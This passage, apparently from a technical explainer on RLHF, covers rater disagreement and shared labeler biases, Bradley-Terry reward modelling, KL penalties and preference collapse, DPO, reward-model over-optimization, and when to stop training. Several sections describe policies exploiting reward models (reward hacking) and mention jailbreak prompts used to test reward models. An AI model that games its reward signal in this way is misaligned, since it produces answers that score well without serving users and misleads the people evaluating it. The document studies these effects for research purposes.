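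A majority vote can help show whether labelers disagree because some of them miss the better answer or because neither answer is clearly better. In the summary data, labelers agreed with researchers 72% of the time on the pairs that had enough repeated labels. If all pairs were equally hard, taking the majority of three labelers should raise agreement to about 78%. If labelers disagreed only on pairs where they were choosing at random, it should stay at 72%. It actually rose to 77%, which suggests that in most disagreements about summaries, one answer was better and labelers sometimes missed it.

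That inference holds only if raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose that on a fifth of the pairs, raters pick the wrong answer 84% of the time, as often as they pick the right answer on the other pairs. They still agree 72.6% of the time, but their overall accuracy falls from 84% to 70%. The agreement rate can't reveal this problem because it stays the same. Collecting more votes makes the wrong answer more likely on those pairs, where a majority of three raters picks it 93% of the time.

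### Shortcuts that raters share

Ziegler and colleagues' "smart copiers" are probably an example of such a shared error. The models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They preferred even the first three sentences of the source to the human summary for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles.

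The labelers were following their instructions, which told them to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 and 29 of the copied ones accurate, compared with 8 and 19 of those from models trained to imitate human summaries. But labelers who just looked for copied sentences could ignore what a summary left out and still agree with one another. The researchers noticed this late because they were retraining the reward model as labels arrived. By the time they identified a poor labeler, they had already trained the reward model on some of that person's choices. For their next summarization project, OpenAI's team collected labels in large batches and stayed in close contact with the labelers.

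Hosking and colleagues tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, with advice to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the share of answers marked as containing a factual error was:

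| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their marks aren't perfectly neutral, and the cautious answers may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter. Still, a 22-point gap is hard to attribute to these two factors.

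The same error then affects preferences. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because better answers sounded more confident. In a separate analysis, a refusal to answer lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality, but the models differed in too many ways to show that RLHF was the reason.

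Raters may also share a bias because they share working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who work under stress, or who move between comparing answers and labeling distressing material, could come to favour some answers, such as those offering quick emotional validation. Averaging over many labels would remove these effects if they were random, but not if the same strain pushed most raters in the same direction, even if each rater worked alone. In that case, a developer who follows the ordinary quality control practice of removing raters for disagreeing with the majority may remove the ones without the bias. The paper presents this shared bias as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and notes that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation.

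### Four reasons for disagreement

Two lawyers who disagree about the lease may do so for quite different reasons:

| Reason | On the lease | How a developer could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One lawyer misreads the break clause | The lawyer changes the answer after rereading the clause |
| Ambiguous prompt | The tenant did not say how long they mean to stay | The lawyers agree once they know |
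| Differing values or tastes | One puts safety first, the other a good location | Each lawyer repeats the same choice next week |
| No settled preference | The answers differ in ways that neither lawyer cares about | The same lawyer chooses differently next week |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of pairs that had divided raters to estimate how common some of these causes are. Raters were divided on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences. Ambiguity in the prompt contributed to the disagreement on 20% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. Differences in length contributed on 38% and 44%, and errors in an answer on 14% and 24%. A pair could have more than one cause.

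They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater error. The samples only partly support this, because three of the authors had to guess each rater's reason from the text. They worked separately on 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement on the full set of causes had a kappa of 0.59 and 0.58 for the two datasets. A person may also prefer the longer answer today and the shorter one tomorrow, so telling a stable taste from an unsettled one requires asking the same person again.

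### Whether raters have the preferences they report

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many recorded preferences may not be genuine preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. In a well-known 1964 study, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related.

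The researchers also looked for inconsistent ratings by the same person in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, both on a scale of about 100 points. The researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to find near-identical prompts that one person had rated more than once. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

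The PRISM figure overstates how often people changed their minds. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies as well as identical prompts, and people can reasonably score different replies differently. In 44 cases the prompt, the reply and the model that wrote it were the same, and the scores still differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

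Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 cases by hand. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no preference to report, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot, such as two different scores for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but wavering view. They report that every inconsistency on greetings and thanks was a non-attitude, but this is close to true by definition, because they classed cases as non-attitudes partly on the grounds that nobody could plausibly have a preference about such content.

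PluriHarms tested how sensitive ratings are to wording, using seven pairs of prompts that 100 people had rated. Three of the pairs made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings for these pairs differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

Their best-known result comes from a third analysis, which asks what happens to majority labels without the inconsistent raters. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater a and theme t:

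$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

A value near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as among unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm than the other half. The researchers also repeatedly drew panels of five raters, since real projects often have few raters per item. In this test, filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. Age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer could not screen for inconsistency with a questionnaire.

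The 18.6% should be treated with caution. In their more detailed account, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 17 prompts flipped when they used only the more consistent raters and 11 when they used only the less consistent ones, but they don't relate either count to the 18.6%. They also say that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves of the raters, and dropping one half would move the average by only about half as much.

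The measure may also favour severe raters. A theme such as self-harm can include both a worried question about risks and a request for a method. A rater who scores these 20 and 95 has a high variance, while one who scores everything on the subject near 100 has a low variance. This alone could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Flipping a label also doesn't necessarily correct it, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

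An obvious objection to their argument is that many comparisons are easy. A lawyer doesn't need a deep conviction to reject an answer that gets the rent wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, and their datasets contain scores for single items, many on sensitive subjects, rather than choices between two answers. They also accept that weak preferences are informative. A person who chooses A three times out of four leans towards A, and a reward model can learn that preference from enough labels.

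OpenAI's work on summaries supports the reply, since its less confident labels were still worth keeping. The evidence from repeated choices is weaker. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The second figure corresponds to 17 of 29 comparisons, too few to distinguish from chance, and the researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their models.

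Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a weak preference and a missing one look the same in a dataset where each person answers only once. More labels would reveal a weak preference but would not create one where none exists. If raters react to wording instead of substance, more labels would only train the reward model to do the same. A developer can check for these problems by asking a small share of the questions twice, some with the answers in the opposite order, which costs far less than repeating the whole dataset.

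### Majorities, distributions and groups

When several people have judged the same pair, the developer has to decide how much of their judgments to keep. A majority label is simple and removes much of the random error, as the rise from 72% to 77% for summaries shows. But a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a five-to-nil vote, and reward models trained on such labels tend to favour one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed.

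It also implies that only one answer can win. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not. In one of their examples, the country's independence could date from 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two of their three judges, so choosing a single winner discards an answer that most judges accepted.

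The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more accepted answers. The count shows that people often accept more than one answer, but not that different communities support different answers. The evidence for that is the participants' written reasons.

A developer can keep the whole distribution of votes instead of reducing it to a majority label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on every rater's label and had them predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. These models were better at telling pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed one, was 0.16 higher. The method needs several raters per pair, so the same budget covers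 fewer pairs. OpenAI usually collected one label per pair of summaries so that it could cover more pairs, which left no distribution to learn from. A distribution also mixes careless votes with considered ones, and it doesn't show who holds which view.

Group-specific labels can show disagreement that a single average hides. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% favoured keeping privileges for the Bumiputera, the Malay and indigenous majority, and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% favoured the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. A single national label would show a near tie, which describes neither group. But group labels require personal information about raters and enough raters in every group, and each group's label is still an average. Chua and colleagues warn against assuming that each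 group has one fixed preference.

For the lease, the developer might compare lawyers who usually act for tenants with those who usually act for landlords. If the two groups reliably want different advice, the developer can keep their labels separate and decide whose judgment the tenant should get. If the lawyers disagree because one thinks "helpful" means reassuring and another thinks it means thorough, the developer should rewrite the question before collecting more labels. Asking everyone twice wouldn't expose that misunderstanding, because each lawyer would give the same answer both times.

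## Turning preferences into a reward and knowing when to stop

The lawyers' comparisons of the answers about the lease give the developer a list of winners and losers, but reinforcement learning requires a number for each answer. Most developers convert the comparisons into numbers with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison.

### From votes to rewards

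The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a positive strength, s, and assumes that answers win in proportion to their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

Now write each strength as exp(r), where r is the answer's reward and can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward, written σ(r_A − r_B). Solving for the difference gives

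$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

If 73% of raters prefer A and 27% prefer B, the difference in reward is log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. An even split gives 0, and a 90% majority gives 2.20.

In the model, odds multiply, though real raters' votes may not follow this rule. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A must beat C in the model by 6 to 1, which is 86% of the votes.

A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. For each comparison, the training loss is

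$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer that the rater chose and y_l the other one. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.5 higher than the other, the loss is 0.47. If it scores it 0.5 lower, the loss is 0.97.

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 73 prefer A. Each vote pushes the difference between the two scores toward the response it favors, and it pushes harder the lower the probability the reward model gave that vote. At a difference of 0.99, the 73 votes for A push with a force of 0.27 each and the 27 votes for B with a force of 0.73 each, so the two sides balance. Most datasets have only one vote per pair, however, and the loss on a single vote keeps falling as the difference grows in that vote's favor. The reward model then learns moderate differences only because similar pairs got opposite votes, or because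 the developer penalizes extreme scores or stops training early.

Only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question about a lease doesn't change any predicted preference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it doesn't change the best policy either. A score of 3.1 for an answer about the lease and 1.4 for a poem therefore doesn't mean that the first is better. By convention, researchers often shift the scores so that they average 0.

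### What a vote leaves out

A vote doesn't record how strong a preference is, so the Bradley-Terry model infers strength from how the votes split. A 73–27 split gives a reward gap of 0.99 whether all the raters were hesitant or two camps were both certain.

Suppose answer A advises the tenant briefly, and answer B adds a paragraph on where to get free legal help. The paragraph slightly annoys 51% of tenants, for whom A is worth 1 point more than B. The other 49% can't afford a lawyer, and for them B is worth 10 points more than A. On average, B is better by 4.39 points (0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 1). But if everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A wins with 51% and its reward is higher by log(51/49), or 0.04, so training on that reward favours leaving the paragraph out.

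*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar hypothetical case. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' votes. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss as the best achievable average benefit divided by the trained policy's average benefit. If each tenant's less preferred answer is worth 0 to them, always giving B yields 4.9 points on average and always giving A yields 0.51, a ratio of 9.6.

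Inconsistent voting can make the loss smaller. If each tenant's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, with the points as rewards, the mild majority would choose A only 73% of the time, while the minority would choose B almost every time. A would then lose with 37% of the votes. People vote less consistently when their preferences are weak, so the votes carry some information about preference strength. *Distortion of AI Alignment* assumes this kind of probabilistic choice and obtains much less pessimistic limits than earlier work, which assumed that people always vote for their favourite.

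### Pooled votes as a Borda count

Raters' votes can depend on things that aren't in the reward model's input, such as their income, how they understood the instructions or the day of the week. Siththaranjan and colleagues call these things hidden context. They proved that a reward model trained on enough votes from such raters, on randomly chosen pairs of answers, ranks the answers by Borda count, a measure named after an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is its average share of the votes against each of the other answers.

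Suppose one answer advises the tenant to sign the lease, a second to sign after an amendment, and a third to refuse. The relaxed lawyers (55%) rank the answers in that order. The cautious lawyers (45%) rank signing after an amendment first, refusing second, and signing as is last.

| Answer | Votes against "sign" | Votes against "amend" | Votes against "refuse" | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
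| Sign | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| Amend | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| Refuse | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

"Amend" gets the highest reward, although 55% of the lawyers prefer "sign" to it. Without "refuse" in the dataset, "sign" would have won. Which of the two leading answers gets the higher reward therefore depends on which weaker answers the developer included. Lawyers can also exploit the rule. If the relaxed lawyers pretended to prefer "refuse" to "amend", the count for "amend" would fall to 0.45 and "sign" would win.

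In this example the Borda winner is a sensible compromise. In the Pell Grant case it harms the people who need the information most, because the rule gives less weight to very strong preferences than an average of benefits would. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous too. They also proved that the pooled ranking matches the average benefit when the hidden differences act as the same kind of random noise on every answer. But if some answers divide people more than others, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

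They tested the effect on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful answer for half of the comparisons and the less harmful one for the other half. The reward model's training data did not show which criterion the raters had used. They then had the model score pairs of one safe and one harmful answer to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. It scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so in 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt.

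Their remedy was a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. It learns the range from single votes, so it doesn't need several raters for each pair. When the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its range, the rate of harmful choices fell to 13.4% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary reward model.

### The charge for moving away

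With a reward model in hand, the developer could train the policy to get the highest score possible. But the reward model has seen only answers like those in its training data, and its scores for very different text may be meaningless. The usual objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

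π_ref is the starting model, which has usually learned to imitate good answers, and β sets the price of moving away from it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that the new policy writes. Its unit is the nat. If the starting model wrote each of two answers half the time and the new policy always writes the first, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

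The best policy has an exact formula. For every answer, r − β log(π/π_ref) must come out the same. If it were higher for A than for B, moving a little probability from B to A would improve the total. Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy thus takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales.

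### How a divided opinion becomes near-certain behaviour

If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer in the pair that split raters 73 to 27, then with β at 0.1, the best policy's odds of writing A over B are exp(0.99/0.1), or about 21,000 to 1. The policy would almost never write B, even though more than a quarter of the raters preferred it.

The penalty is too cheap to prevent this. Moving from an even split to A alone raises the average reward by half of 0.99, or 0.50, while the charge is 0.1 × 0.69, or 0.07. In general, if the starting probabilities are equal, the policy's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β:

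| β | Raters split 73–27 | Raters split 51–49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 21,000 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 10⁴³ to 1 | 55 to 1 |

These odds apply when training runs until it finds the best policy. Real runs usually stop earlier, so a developer has to measure how much variety a trained model has lost.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse". With no penalty, a policy that maximizes reward always gives the answer that 51% of raters prefer. They stress that this can happen even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, because the objective causes it.

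Raising β to 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the starting model favoured neither answer. If it wrote B 100 times as often as A, the new policy would still favour B by 37 to 1, although 73% of raters prefer A. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. With that bonus, the best policy is proportional to exp(r), which matches the raters' split. In their experiments, the policy came closer to the reward model's preferences but did not match them. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for one with 1.3 billion. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) also traces the problem to the KL penalty, which both rewards variety and keeps the policy near the starting model. The paper proposes weighting these two effects separately.

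Matching the raters' split isn't always desirable. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model shouldn't assert it half the time. If the 27% who preferred B overlooked a wrong figure for the rent, the developer wants the model to write A almost every time. If they are tenants with different needs, a model that writes B in 27% of its replies gives it to tenants at random, and most of them would have preferred A. Asking the tenant what they need would work better than either matching the split or almost always writing A.

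### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. The Z term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

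$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big)$$

Here ρ_w is the chosen answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, and ρ_l is the same ratio for the rejected answer.

Training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the policy currently has the two in the wrong order. The policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training, so DPO is simpler and takes less compute. It has the same ideal solution, so it also turns divided opinions into near-certain behaviour.

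### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

At first, training against a reward model usually improves the answers. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimization. Measuring this with human raters would take many labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a policy against each one. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, they could track the "true" quality throughout.

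They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score, R, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

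The constants a and b describe the early gains and the later decline, and their values differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the score peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, and the gain is gone by 16 nats. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

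Larger reward models and more labels both gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped considerably, but training on the same labels four times did not help. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less, but it peaked at almost the same divergence.

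Gao and colleagues distinguish several reasons why the gold score falls behind, one of which is noise. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus random error, choosing high-scoring answers partly selects for positive errors. When the error varies as much as the quality, only half of any gain in score is real. But such noise would only slow the improvement, not reverse it. The decline probably comes from answers unlike any in the training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better in the labeled pairs, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

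In their runs, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. Training settled sooner, but the gold score at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The design also leaves out errors in human judgment, because the gold model's scores are true by definition. Human raters can prefer an answer that only looks right, as the labelers who favoured copied summaries may have done.

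*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for DPO and two related methods, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as

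$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the peak scores far better than M or its square root, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, plain log M fitted about as well.

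Either way, more data helps slowly. By this formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 11% and justifies only 2.3 more nats of divergence. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and reweighting of sampled answers, so their figures don't carry over directly to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

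### Accurate reward models that slow training down

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which matters for training. The four answers in the first section's example, with rewards from 0.9 down to 0.2, had advantages between +0.4 and −0.3. A reward model that gave them 0.53, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 would rank them identically, but the advantages would lie between +0.03 and −0.02, and the policy would hardly change.

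Multiplying all the scores by ten would solve that case, so Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, first put their reward models on a common scale. Even on a common scale, a reward model can clearly separate good answers from terrible ones but give almost the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to write. They proved that as the variance of those scores shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer.

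They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. One had perfect accuracy because they had compressed the true scores without changing their order, but its variance was only 0.111. The ground-truth score rose more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models, including one that ranked only 66% of the policy's own answers correctly but had a variance of 0.630. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the ground truth itself.

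That advantage is temporary, because with longer training the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may fall. A wide spread of scores also doesn't help if the scores are wrong. One publicly available reward model had the highest score variance for every policy tested, and training on it produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the true reward.

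The source of the labeled answers affected both variance and accuracy. The reward model trained only on comparisons between the policy's own answers had a variance of 0.630 and was 66.0% accurate on such answers. The one trained only on comparisons from an existing dataset had a variance of 0.314 and was 58.7% accurate on the policy's answers, but it was more accurate on the dataset's own pairs, at 76.2% against 63.0%. A developer who chose by accuracy on the dataset would have picked the reward model that improved the policy more slowly at first. A reward model also has to suit the policy it will train, because its scores can be widely spread for one policy's answers and close together for another's.

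### When to stop

Neither the reward model's score nor its accuracy on old data shows when the policy has passed its peak. The developer needs evidence from outside the training loop, and a workable procedure is:

1. Before training, set aside prompts and part of the labeling budget. Train a second reward model that the policy will never train on, and choose a limit for the KL divergence.
2. Save a copy of the policy every 50 to 100 updates. Record its divergence and its score from both reward models.
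3. At regular intervals, and at once if the second score levels off while the first keeps rising or if the divergence reaches its limit, have people compare new answers with those of the last approved copy. They shouldn't know which is which.
4. If people no longer prefer the newer answers, go back to the best copy. Either stop there or collect preferences on the current answers, retrain the reward model and begin another round.

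The human comparison is the only one of these checks that measures the preference itself, but it is expensive. The margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about 5 with 400, so a small decline is easy to miss.

A second reward model costs much less to consult. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that over-optimising against one reward model fails to raise the score from another, even when both learned from the same data. A gap between the two scores is therefore a useful warning, though agreement is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Training on the combined score of several reward models reduced reward hacking in their experiments but did not eliminate it, because all the models shared some errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining reward models removes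 independent errors but not shared ones. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from reward models built on separately pretrained language models, which is a reason to build the second one that way, although any mistake the raters shared will still be in the labels for both.

A KL limit needs no labels, but the right value depends on the method, the reward model and the amount of data. A developer can set it using earlier runs in which people checked the answers.

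Automatic stopping rules have had less testing. *EvalStop* (2026) stops a run when the policy's results on separate evaluations decline. It wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs in simulations with curves modelled on those of Gao and colleagues. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to stop training a real 7-billion-parameter model. This worked better than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4 rather than people.

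### Starting another round

Collecting labels on the new policy's answers lets the reward model train on the kind of text it now has to score. Gao and colleagues predicted from their curve that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would add b·d·log k to the gold score, so going from two rounds to four would help as much as going from one to two.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive, provided that every round restarted from the initial model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

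The best results came from training the reward model on the labels from all rounds together and restarting the policy each round. Continuing from the previous round's policy gave the worst results. Once such a policy had over-optimised, its answers had lost variety, and it didn't recover in later rounds, even with a better reward model. Early stopping therefore matters more for a developer who wants to continue from each round's policy instead of restarting.

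### Stopping to ask an expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, built the stopping rule into training. They focused on tasks where an expert can judge answers well but has time for only a few. A strong language model stood in for the expert. Claude Opus 4.1 judged 1,000-word stories by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for AI safety experiments. The expert model wrote detailed feedback and then gave a score. A copy of the weaker model served as the reward model.

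Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. The researchers treated these gains as the maximum and measured what share of them other methods could achieve with fewer expert judgments. Using the weaker model as judge, with the same grading prompt and with training stopped at the peak, achieved 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans.

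The version with the stopping rule changed only the reward model's instructions. The expert judged a sample of current answers, and a language model turned ten of those judgments into grading guidelines. The researchers generated several sets of guidelines and kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's. They then trained the policy for 50 steps and asked the expert to judge 100 new answers. If the expert's average score had dropped by more than one standard deviation, they collected new feedback and rewrote the guidelines. Otherwise they continued training.

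This method achieved up to 35% of the maximum gain for stories, using about 3,000 expert judgments, 50 times fewer than direct training. Almost all of the gain came before the second rewrite. For plans, it also achieved about 35%, with 30 times fewer judgments, but this gain was no better than the plain grading prompt's. The expert spent most of their time checking for over-optimisation and choosing between guidelines, not writing them.

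Retraining the reward model on the expert's feedback worked much better. In these runs, Ye and Benton updated the reward model at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps instead of waiting for over-optimisation.

| Method | Task | Share of the maximum gain | Saving in expert judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines after over-optimisation | Stories | up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| | Plans | up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
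| Retraining at fixed intervals | Stories | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| | Stories | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| | Plans | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Stopping at the right time preserves the policy's gains, but in these experiments further progress depended on how much the reward model could learn from the new feedback. The comparison used two tasks and one or two runs of each method.

The form of the feedback mattered too. When the reward model learned only from the expert's scores, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round, even with as many judgments as the version that used the most. A reward model that learned only from the written comments did as well as one that had both. If this holds for human experts, a lawyer's paragraph on what is wrong with the advice about the break clause would be more useful than a score of 7 out of 10. It may not hold to the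 same degree, because Ye and Benton's expert explained every score at length, which a busy lawyer is unlikely to do.

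## Learning from one score at the end of a long answer

Whether a reward model, a program or a lawyer scores the lease answer, the score arrives once, after the last of 600 words. Written out token by token, the usual reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < T \\ R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \end{cases}$$

where T is the last token, x the prompt and y the finished answer. RLHF usually also deducts the KL penalty at every token, but as Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that deduction contains no information about how to raise R. The policy-gradient update needs an advantage for every token, so the training algorithm has to derive hundreds of advantages from one number.

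### From one score to an update

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, trains an extra model to predict the final score from the text so far. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives the advantage of a token as the change in that prediction:

$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

V(s_t) is the predicted score before the token, and V(s_{t+1}) is the predicted score after it. After the last token, the actual score is known and replaces the prediction. The textbook's version can also discount later rewards, but language tasks usually leave this out.

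Suppose the value model predicts 0.5 for the lease answer before the first word. The prediction rises to 0.7 after a good paragraph on the break clause and falls to 0.4 after a sentence with the wrong deposit, and the final score is 0.45. The paragraph, the sentence and the remaining text then have total advantages of +0.2, −0.3 and +0.05. PPO makes the paragraph more likely and the sentence less likely, although the reward model scored only the whole answer.

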